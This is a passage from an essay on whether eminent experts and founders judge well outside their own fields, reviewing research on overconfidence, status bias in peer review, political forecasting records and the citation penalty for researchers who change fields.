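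Luck on the test exaggerates the pattern. Some people score in the bottom quarter because they had a bad day, so a fair estimate of their usual ability looks like overconfidence. Statisticians call this regression to the mean: people selected for an extreme score on one measure tend to be less extreme on any other. Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller made this criticism in 2002. Largely because of their work, *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (Mars, 2026) treats the effect as mostly an artefact. In 2020 Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski tested the intelligence of 929 people with methods designed to avoid the problem, and found little sign that low scorers were worse than others at judging themselves.

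The weakest students did think they were above average, but the criticism casts doubt on the claim that their incompetence was the reason. One of Kruger and Dunning's own results is harder to explain as an artefact. According to Gizmodo, they gave some students training that helped them grade themselves, and the overestimates of the poor performers among them disappeared. Regression to the mean would have affected students with and without the training alike.

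Criticism of experts who make judgements outside their field doesn't depend on the disputed claim that unskilled people are especially poor at judging their own ability. If people in general have only a rough idea of how well they are doing, a physicist can be badly overconfident about economics without any special defect. Kruger and Dunning tested students on everyday skills, so they didn't find out whether excelling at one thing makes people better or worse at noticing that they are bad at another.

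### Permission to stop listening

Feeling like an expert might also make people less willing to hear objections. Ottati, Price and colleagues (2015) call this "earned dogmatism" in *When self-perceptions of expertise increase closed-minded cognition*. They propose that society allows experts to be more dogmatic than others, and that people who come to see themselves as experts use that permission. They report six experiments that support this.

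In 2018 the psychologist Robert Calin-Jageman published direct replications, which repeated the original procedures as closely as possible, and found the effect with only some ways of making people feel expert. An effect that depends on how the experimenter makes people feel expert may be a poor guide to what decades of real success do. The experiments also mostly measured how open-minded people were within the subject in which they had come to feel expert, so they concern overconfidence within a field rather than outside it. A laureate in chemistry, for example, might feel entitled to ignore critics of his chemistry and still listen to an economist.

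People's beliefs about another field's methods may matter more. Ballantyne and Dunning's *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf* describes a survey, led by Stephanie de Oliveira Chen, on why people dismiss scientists' conclusions about vaccines, climate change, genetically modified organisms and nuclear power. Those who dismissed them mostly knew little about scientific method and thought scientists were free to say whatever they liked. A physicist knows this isn't true of physicists, and probably knows it isn't true of vaccine researchers. But if he thinks it is true of economists, he has the same reason to dismiss them as the respondents had to dismiss climate scientists.

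*Epistemic Trespassing in Public Discourse*, a University of Michigan research plan by Dunning and Ballantyne, lists this kind of distrust as a likely cause of trespassing, along with people's sense of their own expertise and the facts they use to think about the topic. These were hypotheses for the project to test.

### A laureate's name on a finance paper

An outsider's overconfidence matters more if other people share his view of himself. Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations, wrote a finance paper with Sabiou Inoua, a junior researcher at the same institute who had 42. The editor of the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited about 3,300 researchers to review it. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) compares the responses of reviewers who saw only Smith's name on the manuscript, only Inoua's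 name or no name.

| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabiou Inoua | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Vernon Smith | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |

These 313 reviewers had all accepted an invitation that named no author, so Smith's name could not have drawn more of his admirers into the group. When the invitation did name Smith, 39% of those who replied agreed to review the paper, compared with 31% when it named no author.

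If an editor asked two independent reviewers and went ahead only if neither recommended rejection, the paper would pass about 60% of the time under Smith's name and 12% under Inoua's.

A reviewer could defend some of this, because Smith has a long record of good work and an apparent mistake in his argument is more likely than usual to be the reviewer's misunderstanding. But reviewers who saw his name also rated the paper's figures and tables more highly, though they could judge those by looking at them. Huber and colleagues compare this with the halo effect, in which a good impression of one thing about a person improves the rating of everything else. They think personal loyalty is an unlikely explanation, because few reviewers can have known Smith and he would not have learned who they were.

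This is strong evidence of a status effect among trained specialists, though it comes from one paper and one laureate. No one knows how good the paper was, so it isn't clear whether the reviewers who saw Smith's name were too kind or those who saw no name were too harsh. Smith was also writing in his own field, economics, and reviewers had every reason to think he knew finance. If specialists with the whole manuscript react this strongly to a name, radio listeners, who have only the name and a few sentences, may well do the same. But listeners may also notice that the name belongs to someone from another field, which these reviewers had no need to consider.

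### Politics and coloured shapes

Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic spillovers*, tested whether trust in someone on one subject carries over to an unrelated subject. American volunteers sorted coloured shapes into "blaps" and "not blaps", and learned after each guess whether they had been right. In between, they said whether they agreed with political statements, such as that a lower voting age would interest young people in politics. They also saw answers supposedly given by four other people, each represented by a picture of an animal, but actually produced by a computer. Two of the four usually shared the volunteer's politics and two usually didn't. In each pair, one sorted 80% of the shapes correctly and the other only 50%, no better than chance.

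Later, the volunteers sorted more shapes, and each time they could choose between two of these advisers and see the chosen one's answer. The experimenters had promised a bonus for good performance, so the volunteers had a financial reason to choose whoever was good at shapes. The figures come from the first experiment, in which 97 people completed this stage.

| Adviser | Rated skill at shapes, out of 100 | Share of all choices |
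|---|---|---|
| Shared the volunteer's politics, good at shapes | 75 | 33% |
| Shared the volunteer's politics, no better than chance | 69 | 30% |
| Opposed politics, good at shapes | 63 | 24% |
| Opposed politics, no better than chance | 56 | 13% |

Volunteers noticed skill, but they rated an adviser who shared their politics and was only guessing as more skilled than a skilled adviser with the opposite politics. They also chose the guesser more often. In a second experiment, 101 people also rated the guesser as more skilled, but the difference in how often they chose each adviser was small enough to be due to chance.

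The volunteers had seen a running record of who was right, which listeners almost never get, but political agreement still distorted what they learned from it. The experiment probably exaggerates how common this distortion is, because the people who reached the last stage had paid close attention to politics, or at least to how similar the advisers were to them. To get that far, they had to identify which advisers resembled them on at least eleven of twelve questions, and more than a third of those who began the first experiment failed.

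Sorting shapes has little to do with politics, so this experiment tests whether trust carries over to a distant subject, but it doesn't test the effect of eminence. A famous chemist who talks about taxes benefits if trust earned through skill spreads to political questions. Marks and colleagues studied the reverse, whether political agreement makes people trust someone's skill. Their closest test of the chemist's case was to ask volunteers how similar each adviser seemed to them. Being good at sorting shapes made a like-minded adviser seem slightly more similar, but made no difference for an adviser with opposed politics. The researchers never asked whether volunteers would trust a good shape-sorter's judgement about the voting age.

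### Hearing experts outside their field

Readers seem to notice when academics leave their subject. Social Science Space (2026) reports research in which readers placed more trust in academics who wrote within their field, such as economists on the economy or management scholars on firms, and were willing to pay more for what they wrote. Most of this advantage disappeared when academics wrote about something else. This agrees with Güngör and colleagues' finding that a relevant degree matters much more to people than a famous university.

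The same research is relevant to founders because readers initially trusted a scholar more than a practitioner. An author with both backgrounds tended to be less credible, so a founder may gain little by mentioning a university post in her introduction. *Authors' academic but not personal expertise affects message credibility in science communication* reports broadly similar results from three experiments, in which an author's academic expertise changed how credible readers found a text but personal expertise did not.

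These results are about ordinary academics, whose names meant nothing to the readers. When an unknown physicist writes about wages, readers know only that the writer is from another field, whereas they have heard of a laureate. Huber and colleagues showed that fame matters when the subject is within the person's field, and the research on readers shows that a person's field matters when they are unknown. Neither shows what happens when a famous person speaks on a subject outside their field.

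An economist debating a physicist may also start at a disadvantage. Lab Manager's *How Much Trust Do People Have in Different Types of Scientists* reports that University of Amsterdam researchers asked people how much they trusted scientists in 45 fields, and that political scientists and economists came last. A listener might therefore trust physicists more than economists in general, and remember that wages are the economist's subject only if somebody points it out.

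*Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert economist opinion* (2020) found that people are also more open to economists' views when they are aware of their own ignorance. The minimum wage may be especially hard for economists to explain to the public because almost everyone has had a job or bought a meal, and few people feel ignorant about either.

### Why the confident ones are on the air

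Researchers who answer a private survey say they know little outside their discipline, and readers give academics little credit there. Confident outsiders are still common in public debate, partly because journalists choose whom to put on the air and the people they approach choose whether to accept.

Overconfident scientists can seem more common than they are if they accept more invitations to speak. In an invented example, ten of a hundred scientists are overconfident about economics and accept every invitation to discuss it. The other ninety know their limits and accept one invitation in ten. If a producer invites all hundred, nineteen accept, and ten of those are overconfident. Listeners who judge scientists by these guests would conclude that most are overconfident about economics, although only one in ten is.

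Someone who does accept an invitation to comment has little reason to be tentative. A producer can't do much with a guest who answers "I don't know", and will probably call somebody else next time. Ballantyne describes microphones switched on, cameras zooming in and journalists coaxing sound bites out of experts, who may find trespassing "all but impossible to resist". For a founder, confidence is also part of the job, because investors and new employees are unlikely to follow someone who says she has no idea whether the company will work.

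Audiences also encourage overconfidence. In 2004 Paul Price and Eric Stone showed people the forecasts of two imaginary financial advisers, one of whom gave more extreme probabilities than his record justified. People tended to prefer him and to think he knew more. In a 2007 study by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues, mock jurors at first believed a confident witness more than a hesitant one. This could reverse once they learned that the confident witness had made a mistake and the hesitant one had been wrong only about something she was unsure of. So audiences can punish overconfidence when they see the error. They seldom do so after a radio interview about the minimum wage, because the figures arrive years later and listeners don't go back to the recording. Philip Tetlock's research on political experts suggests that fame may even be associated with worse forecasts.

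When Friedrich Hayek received the Nobel prize in economics in 1974, he said at the banquet that he would have advised against creating it, because it gives one person "an authority which in economics no man ought to possess". He said that the press treats a laureate as competent on all the problems of society, until he may come to believe it himself. He added that laureates are even made to feel a public duty to speak about problems they haven't studied closely, and suggested that they swear an oath never to go beyond their competence in public.

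Hayek thought the danger was smaller in the natural sciences, where a laureate mainly influences fellow experts, who soon correct him if he goes beyond his expertise. But this correction works only when he is talking to them. When a physicist discusses wages on the radio, other physicists have no reason to check what he says, and the labour economists who could check it may not be listening.

Paul Nurse, a biologist who shared the 2001 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine, later warned new laureates against "believing you are expert in almost everything" and hiding behind the prize's authority. He and Hayek both knew this pressure at first hand, but their warnings don't establish how many laureates give in to it. Laureates who never felt the pressure would have had little reason to mention it, and Hayek had been suspicious of concentrated authority in economics long before he won his prize.

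### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have tested eminent people for both accuracy and confidence, in their own field and far from it. A researcher could do this by recruiting prize-winning scientists and successful founders, along with less celebrated people of the same age and training. All would answer questions with known answers about their own field, a neighbouring one and a distant one such as housing policy, and say how sure they were of each answer. They could also decline to answer. Housing economists and members of the public would take the same test.

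Comparing each person's results inside and outside their own field would show whether confidence falls as fast as accuracy. Comparing the celebrated people with their peers would show whether eminence makes a difference. If both groups were less accurate outside their field but only the peers were less confident, the usual complaint about laureates would be right. If the celebrated people declined to answer most of the housing questions, the complaint would have more to do with which laureates journalists choose to interview than with laureates in general.

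Mars predicts that experts will do worse than complete beginners on problems that resemble those of their own field but have different causes, because the resemblance triggers confident habits that beginners don't have. He writes as if this were already established, but he presents only a theory, with no new data, and promises an experiment later. The chemists who advised the imaginary Soviet ministry did about as well as undergraduates. That result fits a lack of transfer better than harm from expertise, although the problem may not have looked enough like chemistry to mislead them.

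Recruiting the right laureates would be difficult, because they are few and busy, and those who agree to take a test on housing policy are probably not the kind Nurse was worried about. Questions with settled answers are also the easier part of public debate, in which outsiders more often argue about what a new law would do. Founders would be hard to test on their "own field", since few of them have a body of questions that others in their business would answer the same way.

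An experiment on audiences would be far cheaper because it needs no laureates. Researchers could give thousands of people the same short statement about the minimum wage and randomly vary the speaker's field (physics or economics) and status (Nobel laureate or unknown). If the prize added as much trust for the physicist as for the economist, listeners would be giving credit for fame regardless of the field in which it was earned. Since agreement has such a large effect, the researchers would have to ask participants beforehand for their views on the minimum wage.

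## Forecasting records of specialists and outsiders

Researchers can use forecasts to compare specialists with outsiders on open social questions, because the outcomes eventually become known. A physicist and a labour economist can each estimate in January how likely unemployment is to rise by December, and a year later anyone can score their estimates. Either could be right once by luck, so a fair comparison needs hundreds of forecasts.

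### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts for almost twenty years and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), a paper by Tetlock and colleagues, reports a total of about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. A review of his later book *Superforecasting* gives 82,361 predictions, probably because it counts each possible outcome of a question separately.

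Collins describes the method in *Expert Political judgment*, his summary of Tetlock's 2005 book. Each question had three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, and the expert divided ten points among them. Tetlock then scored calibration and discrimination, which is high when an expert gives high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. Someone who always gives each outcome one chance in three is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one outcome in three comes true, but has no discrimination, so these forecasts would not help a minister plan a budget.

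The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged twelve years' experience, yet they barely did better than that rule. They were also overconfident. About 15% of the events they gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of those they considered certain did not. Tetlock said in a Knowledge at Wharton interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that events his experts thought 90% likely happened about 70% of the time.

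Tetlock also compared specialists with people forecasting outside their specialty, whom he called dilettantes. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017), which Tetlock co-wrote, reports that the dilettantes were no less accurate. They were still sophisticated professionals, as LeCompte points out in *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review. Like the political scientists in Voss's experiment who didn't specialise in the Soviet Union, they probably knew a good deal about how governments usually behave. Undergraduates at Berkeley, who knew less, forecast worse than the experts. So some knowledge of politics helped, but the benefit soon levelled off. A physicist might have scored anywhere between the undergraduates and the dilettantes, so the dilettantes' results don't show that a physicist would have matched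 the specialists.

Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reports that experts predicted less accurately than simple rules that extended the recent past into the future, and much less accurately than proper statistical models. LeCompte, however, reports that people beat or tied some of the cruder rules. Forecasters did badly partly because they expected too much change, and specialists expected more of it than dilettantes did. Someone who has studied a fragile government for years can think of many ways it might fall, and each makes a collapse seem more likely.

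How experts thought affected their accuracy more than how much they knew. Tetlock used the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's labels for two styles of thinking. Hedgehogs apply one big idea to everything, while foxes combine many small ideas and distrust grand theories. Foxes forecast better, partly because they learned more from their mistakes. After a wrong forecast, foxes changed their views by 59% of the amount that probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19%. If a failed forecast ought to reduce an economist's confidence in her theory from 80% to 50%, a typical fox would drop to about 62% and a typical hedgehog to about 74%.

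LeCompte adds that people who forecast unusually well in their own area also did so outside it. This is the study's most encouraging result for outsiders, because it suggests that some people's forecasting skill carries over between subjects. But Nobel committees don't test for that skill, and a physicist with an excellent laboratory record could still be a hedgehog about economics.

Tetlock found that the experts whom the media consulted most were more overconfident than the others. The New Atlantis quotes his remark that there is "no reason for supposing" that distinguished contributors to top journals read emerging situations better than journalists or attentive newspaper readers do. Journalists may prefer hedgehogs because they give bold, quotable answers, so the study can't show that fame makes anyone's judgement worse. The finding is still a reason for producers not to treat a guest's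 earlier appearances as a recommendation.

In Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock* (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan accepts that experts are overconfident about controversial questions, but objects that Tetlock left out the questions on which they agree. An economist who can't forecast next year's growth may still know that a tariff usually raises the price of imported goods. Caplan expected "crackpots" to use Tetlock's book to argue for giving protectionism equal time, but the book's evidence doesn't support that argument.

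Another limitation, which Moore and colleagues mention, is that Tetlock's experts had no reward for accuracy, no training in probability and no timely feedback. They therefore lacked one of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for learning from experience. From 2011 to 2015 the US intelligence agencies sponsored a forecasting tournament that provided much of what these experts had lacked. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* says the questions mostly concerned events more than a month but less than a year ahead. The winning team, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, recruited its forecasters through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. Moore and colleagues analysed 494,552 of their forecasts and found them overconfident by only about 3 percentage points. An hour of training roughly halved this overconfidence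 over the following year. The forecasters with the best records became known as superforecasters.

The shorter horizon may explain part of the improvement. According to Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024), professional economic forecasters were underconfident about growth and inflation less than a year away, but overconfident about them one to two years away, when they gave too little chance to large surprises. A finance minister who wants to know what her tax cut will do needs a longer-range forecast.

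### A year of social change

Tetlock's questions were mostly about governments, wars and economies. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) covers slower changes in American society. The project, led by the psychologist Igor Grossmann, used twelve monthly measures, including life satisfaction, support for each party, political polarization, and racial and gender bias. In spring 2020, 86 teams of researchers received 39 months of data and forecast the next twelve months. That autumn, 120 teams forecast the last six of those months with newer data.

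The project compared the teams with three methods that need no knowledge of society: repeating the historical average, adding random steps like those in past data, and extending the past trend in a straight line. In the first round, the researchers beat all three methods on only one of the twelve measures, explicit bias about women and careers. In the second round, they beat all three on five measures, but their errors on polarization were about twice as large as those of the straight-line method.

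The project also gave the same data to 802 members of the public. The researchers were more accurate than the public on four measures and no better on the other eight. The evidence for a difference was strong only for life satisfaction.

Teams did slightly better if a member had published research on the measure they were forecasting, although this explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy. The teams' confidence in their forecasts was unrelated to accuracy. How they used the data seems to have mattered more. Teams that built forecasts from past data tended to beat the public in the first round, while those that relied on theory or intuition did not. Simple statistical models also did better than complicated ones.

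An outsider who is good with numbers might therefore do fairly well at this sort of forecasting. Extending a trend line cautiously doesn't require a theory of prejudice, and a physicist may be less tempted than a social psychologist to forecast from a theory instead. But doing well wouldn't show that he understood prejudice.

The pandemic made 2020 a hard year to forecast. In the first round, errors were larger for the first six months than for the last six, when several measures began returning to normal. Teams could see how accurate their first forecasts were before revising them, but their revised forecasts were no more accurate than those of new teams. Participants volunteered and chose which measures to forecast. The project recruited particularly among social psychologists, decision-making researchers and data scientists, so the results don't show how sociologists or economists would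 do on questions closer to their own work.

### Who can predict an experiment?

Policy advisers more often need to know what a particular change would do. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) tested how well academics could predict such effects. Online workers spent ten minutes pressing two keys alternately, earning a point for each pair. The experimenters randomly assigned them different incentives, such as a few cents for every 100 points, a donation to charity or a comparison with other workers.

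The experimenters gave forecasters the results for three of the groups and asked them to predict the results for the other fifteen. They sent the survey to 314 behavioural economists, other economists and psychologists, and 208 made all the predictions. Doctoral students, undergraduates, business students and online workers also made the predictions.

| Experts whose predictions were averaged | Average error, in points |
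|---|---|
| 1 | 169 |
| 5 | 114 |
| 20 | 99 |
| All 208 | 93 |

The average of all the experts' predictions came within about 5% of the workers' actual output and was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts. But DellaVigna and Pope could not identify the more accurate experts from their CVs. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors. Researchers with many citations did no better than those with few, although the experts had expected their most-cited colleagues to do best. Having written a paper on the kind of incentive in question didn't help either.

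Whether experts beat outsiders depended on how the economists DellaVigna and Pope scored their forecasts. Experts more accurately predicted how many points participants would earn under each incentive, but undergraduates, business students and online workers did as well at ranking the fifteen incentives from least to most effective. When the economists averaged the predictions within each group of forecasters, the online workers' ranking matched the true one better than the experts' did, with a correlation of 0.95 against 0.83. The online workers had guessed too low for almost every incentive, which made their point predictions less accurate but left their ranking intact, and a manager needs only the ranking to choose the most effective incentive.

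Past accuracy was a better guide to who would forecast well than academic rank or citations. People who predicted the effect of one incentive well tended to do well on the others, so DellaVigna and Pope used accuracy on some predictions to select the best fifth of the undergraduates and doctoral students. On other predictions, these students were about 15% more accurate than the experts.

This is one artificial task, and most people spent only a few minutes on each set of predictions. DellaVigna and Pope think experts might have a clearer advantage where economic or institutional details matter, as in pricing or health insurance. Researchers can also misjudge how far their own results apply. *Stability of Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2022) found that experts overestimated how much the results would vary between groups of people.

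### Domain experts and superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, held a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters answered the same questions about threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found no overall difference in accuracy between the two groups, which had 169 participants in total. Both groups easily beat educated members of the public, who did about as well as a tournament participant at the 3rd percentile. But as individuals, neither specialists nor superforecasters beat the rules "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue".

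A few results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* show how two groups can reach the same average by making different mistakes.

| Question | What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-level result by AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Achieved in July 2025 | 8.6% chance | 2.3% chance |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $7.50 per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 |
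| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | 0.01 million tonnes | 0.60 million | 0.32 million |

The specialists expected more from AI, hydrogen and carbon capture than the superforecasters did. Their forecasts were slightly more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI, but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. People who work on a technology know what is about to become possible, but they may also be the most inclined to believe in it, and the scores can't show how much each of these affected their forecasts.

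Superforecasters are outsiders whose forecasting skill has been tested. They did about as well as specialists, which is good evidence that some outsiders can forecast well but gives little reason to trust an outsider who hasn't been tested. The questions were also more about technology, weapons and energy than social policy, and the simple rules did well partly because many unlikely events didn't happen.

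### A thousand founders

A founder might answer that he has a record too, because he got rich by betting on an idea that others rejected. His success is weaker evidence of good judgement if luck has a large effect on results.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 founders each start a company. Each company's result, in points above or below the average, is the founder's skill plus luck. Skill and luck are unrelated, and each follows a bell curve. About two-thirds of founders are within 10 points of the average for skill and within 20 points for luck.

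When two unrelated quantities are added together, the squares of their spreads also add. Skill contributes 10² = 100 and luck contributes 20² = 400, so skill accounts for 100 out of 500, or one-fifth, of the variation in results. On average, skill also accounts for one-fifth of a successful founder's lead.

| Invented example | Lead over the average founder | From skill | From luck |
|---|---|---|---|
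| Best result of the 1,000 | 72 points | 14 | 58 |
| Average of the ten best results | 59 points | 12 | 47 |
| The same ten founders' next companies | 12 points | 12 | 0 |

The winner is probably better than average, but about 80 of the 1,000 founders have more than 14 points of skill. The most skilled founder would come first only about 3% of the time. She starts with a lead of about 32 points, but one of the 999 others will nearly always have been very lucky.

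Nobody knows the real proportions of skill and luck for founders, and they must differ between businesses. If skill varied as much as luck, half the winner's lead would come from skill. Repeated success would also be better evidence of skill. If each founder had started four companies with separate luck, the luck in their average result would vary only half as much, and skill would again account for half the lead.

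One person's or firm's successes are rarely independent of each other. The management researcher Jerker Denrell points out in Harvard Business Review's *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013) that a firm that has had a lucky year starts the next one with an advantage. A founder's second company benefits from the money, contacts and reputation that came with the first. Investment funds provide a cleaner test because investors can compare them with the market every year. Scientific American cites a study in which only 13 of 452 managed funds beat the market average between 1990 and 2009. It also cites the economist Burton Malkiel's observation that the winners in one period aren't the winners in the next.

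### Getting the extreme call right

In the example, the founder's success was still evidence of skill, though weak. Denrell and Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that correctly predicting an extreme event can even count against the forecaster.

Suppose inflation is 2% in nineteen quarters and 6% in one. A cautious forecaster predicts 2% every quarter, and a bold one predicts 6%. Only the bold forecaster foresees the jump, and newspapers may praise him for it. Anyone who judged the two on that quarter alone would choose him, but his average error over all twenty quarters is 3.8 percentage points, against 0.2 for the cautious forecaster.

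Denrell and Fang studied three years of interest rate and inflation forecasts that economists and analysts had given to the *Wall Street Journal*. The analyst with the best record on extreme outcomes had the worst record overall. Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* gives the example of Sung Won Sohn, who correctly predicted high inflation when most others expected it to be low. He credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker who couldn't keep up with demand for his $250 jeans. In the two previous periods, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 forecasters.

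Part of this pattern follows from looking only at extreme events, since people who often make extreme forecasts will be right about more of these events. The warning still holds, because journalists and audiences also look only at extreme events when they judge records. Ordinary economic forecasts are also too extreme, though less so. Halperin and Mazlish studied forecasts from 89 countries and found that unusually high ones tended to be too high and unusually low ones too low.

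Denrell thinks the argument applies to entrepreneurs who become rich from one big idea. That is probably true of their forecasting, but founders don't need to be right most of the time. An investor who loses everything she put into nineteen companies can still do very well if the twentieth returns her money a hundredfold, so bold bets may be sensible in business even when most fail. If a government raises the minimum wage on the same principle, workers bear the losses when it fails, and no single success will bring them a hundredfold return.

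### What the scores leave out

A rule that predicts no change may win a forecasting contest, but a minister can't use it to estimate how raising the minimum wage would affect next year's employment, because it gives the same figure whether or not she raises it. Tetlock didn't try to score experts on their predictions of policies' effects, which are often disputed even afterwards. He told Knowledge at Wharton that political experts are very good at posing insightful questions, imagining possible futures and sketching options.

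Explaining something and forecasting it can be different skills. A doctor may know why a patient's hip broke but not which of her other patients will fall this winter. The Forecasting Collaborative notes that social scientists' training usually emphasises explanation, and that many of them study individuals in controlled settings. An effect that is real in a laboratory may be too small to notice in a whole society, where many other things are changing. Forecasts can also combine several questions. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) says this of forecasts that depend on both what AI can do and how fast the economy adopts it. A specialist who understands one part well might still get the overall forecast wrong.

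Policy design depends on details that forecasting tournaments seldom cover. Suppose a minister wants to cut payroll tax for firms with fewer than fifty employees. An economist who has studied such limits may warn her that some firms will stop hiring at forty-nine. If the minister drops the limit, the economist has improved the law without making a forecast that anyone could score. An outsider with an excellent record of forecasting unemployment might never have thought of the problem.

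Specialists can't assume that they are better at predicting cause and effect. In DellaVigna and Pope's study, experts were no better than online workers at telling which incentives would work best. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that forecasting tournaments are badly suited to questions with slow feedback, and treat better explanations and policies as aims separate from better forecasts. Researchers could compare specialists and outsiders directly on policies that a government is willing to test by lottery. Before a job-training trial began, for example, they could ask labour economists, physicists and founders to predict its effect on earnings and suggest changes to the scheme, then test some of those changes.

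## What happens when researchers change fields

Scientists who change fields have months or years to read about the new subject, whereas outsiders in forecasting studies often spend only minutes on a question. The scientists also publish work that specialists can judge. For *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (*Nature*, 2025), Hill, Yin and colleagues analysed 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015. They found that the further researchers moved from their recent work, the less often their new papers became highly cited.

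### Measuring a pivot

Hill and colleagues call a change of direction a pivot, and calculate its size from the journals a paper cites. Suppose the physicist who studies turbulence writes a paper about wages. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Journal | Citations in his papers of the last three years | Citations in the new paper |
|---|---|---|
| Journal of Fluid Mechanics | 30 | 0 |
| Physics of Fluids | 40 | 3 |
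| Journal of Labor Economics | 0 | 4 |

Each column of numbers can be drawn as an arrow, and the pivot size is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. Multiplying the numbers in each row and adding the results gives 30×0 + 40×3 + 0×4 = 120. The arrows' lengths are √(30² + 40²) = 50 and √(3² + 4²) = 5. The cosine is 120 / (50 × 5) = 0.48, so the pivot size is 0.52.

The new paper's pivot size would be 1 if it cited only journals that he had not cited before, and 0 if it cited his two usual journals in the usual proportion, even if it was about wages. The measure therefore misses outsiders who write about a new subject without reading what its specialists have published.

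A pivot of 0.52 is not unusual. The median in 2020 was 0.60 for papers that weren't about COVID-19, because there are about 40,000 journals and researchers often move from one journal to a similar one. When researchers move from one of 22 broad fields to another, their average pivot rises from about 0.5 to about 0.7.

### The pivot penalty

Hill and colleagues count a paper as high-impact if it is among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were high-impact, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. Moving to a new broad field was associated with a drop of about 40% in the chance of writing a high-impact paper.

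Differences between researchers seem to explain only a modest part of the penalty, even if weaker researchers change direction more often. *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, compared each researcher's papers with the same person's other papers. The smallest pivots were 2.1 percentage points more likely than the rest to be high-impact, and the largest were 1.8 points less likely. The gap is roughly 4 points, compared with 5.2 in the raw figures.

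Papers with small pivots were three to seven times as likely as those with large ones to reach the top 10%, 1% or 0.1% of citations, and large pivots were rarest among the most-cited papers. The data therefore don't support the idea that changing fields is a sensible gamble because it occasionally leads to a great discovery, even if it usually fails.

Figures based on published papers also leave out the attempts that no journal accepted. Hill and colleagues followed 1.07 million preprints, which are papers posted online before a journal accepts them. Within five years, journals had published nearly all of the preprints with the smallest pivots, but only two-thirds of those with the largest. If 2.2% of published large-pivot papers become high-impact and a third of large-pivot attempts go unpublished, then about 1.5% of those attempts lead to a high-impact paper.

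The penalty appeared in 93.5% of the 153 fields with enough papers to test, and it has grown steeper over five decades. The ten exceptions, which include visual arts and crafts, account for 0.18% of papers. Inventors face a similar penalty. About 8.0% of patents with the smallest pivots became highly cited, compared with 3.8% of those with the largest.

### Knowledge or reputation

These figures could reflect prejudice against newcomers more than weakness in their work. The evolutionary biologist C. Brandon Ogbunu, in Undark's *The Many Perils of the 'Pivot Penalty'*, thinks the study supports the cynical view that recognition in science depends on networks and pedigree. Researchers who enter a new field leave behind the colleagues who know them and read their papers. When Ogbunu helped write a study of American prisons during the pandemic, a colleague told him he couldn't see how it related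 to Ogbunu's expertise. Ogbunu accepts that some of the penalty is fair, because a cell biologist who takes up linguistics has a lot to learn.

Hill and colleagues tested the reputation explanation by comparing papers that the same researcher had published in the same journal in the same year. These papers had much the same readers, so an unfamiliar audience could hardly explain why some did worse than others. The penalty was only about a quarter less steep. It also appeared among investors, who have little reason to care about academic networks. A company's share price tended to rise by less when it received a patent that was far from its inventors' earlier work.

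The references suggest another explanation. Earlier research had found that highly cited papers mostly combine sources that researchers in the field often cite together, and add a few unusual combinations. Papers with large pivots had plenty of unusual combinations but few ordinary ones. Newcomers seem to bring new ideas to a field without knowing enough about its existing work. The researchers in Schraagen's study had a similar difficulty when they designed logical but impractical experiments on taste.

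Researchers may also change direction because they have run out of good ideas, in which case their next papers would have done badly anyway. Hill and colleagues therefore looked for events that pushed people to move. They compared 18,505 researchers who had repeatedly cited a paper that was later retracted with similar researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. After the retraction, the first group made larger pivots and wrote fewer high-impact papers than the comparison group. This is better evidence that moving does harm, though the first group had also lost a result they had built on, which could itself have hurt their later work.

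COVID-19 drew many researchers into a new field. Hill and colleagues compared 83,000 papers on the disease with 2.63 million others from 2020, according to Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?*. The median pivot, a measure of how far a paper departs from its authors' previous work, was 0.82 for COVID papers. Citations had not had time to build up, so the researchers judged these papers by the record of the journals that accepted them. COVID papers did better than average, as one would expect given how much editors wanted them, but they did worse the further their authors had moved from their previous work.

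The penalty appeared among COVID papers in 59.5% of the 111 fields tested, compared with 89.5% of fields for other papers that year. Some of these fields had as few as twenty COVID papers, so chance may explain part of the difference. Specialists may also have had less of an advantage on a disease that nobody had studied before.

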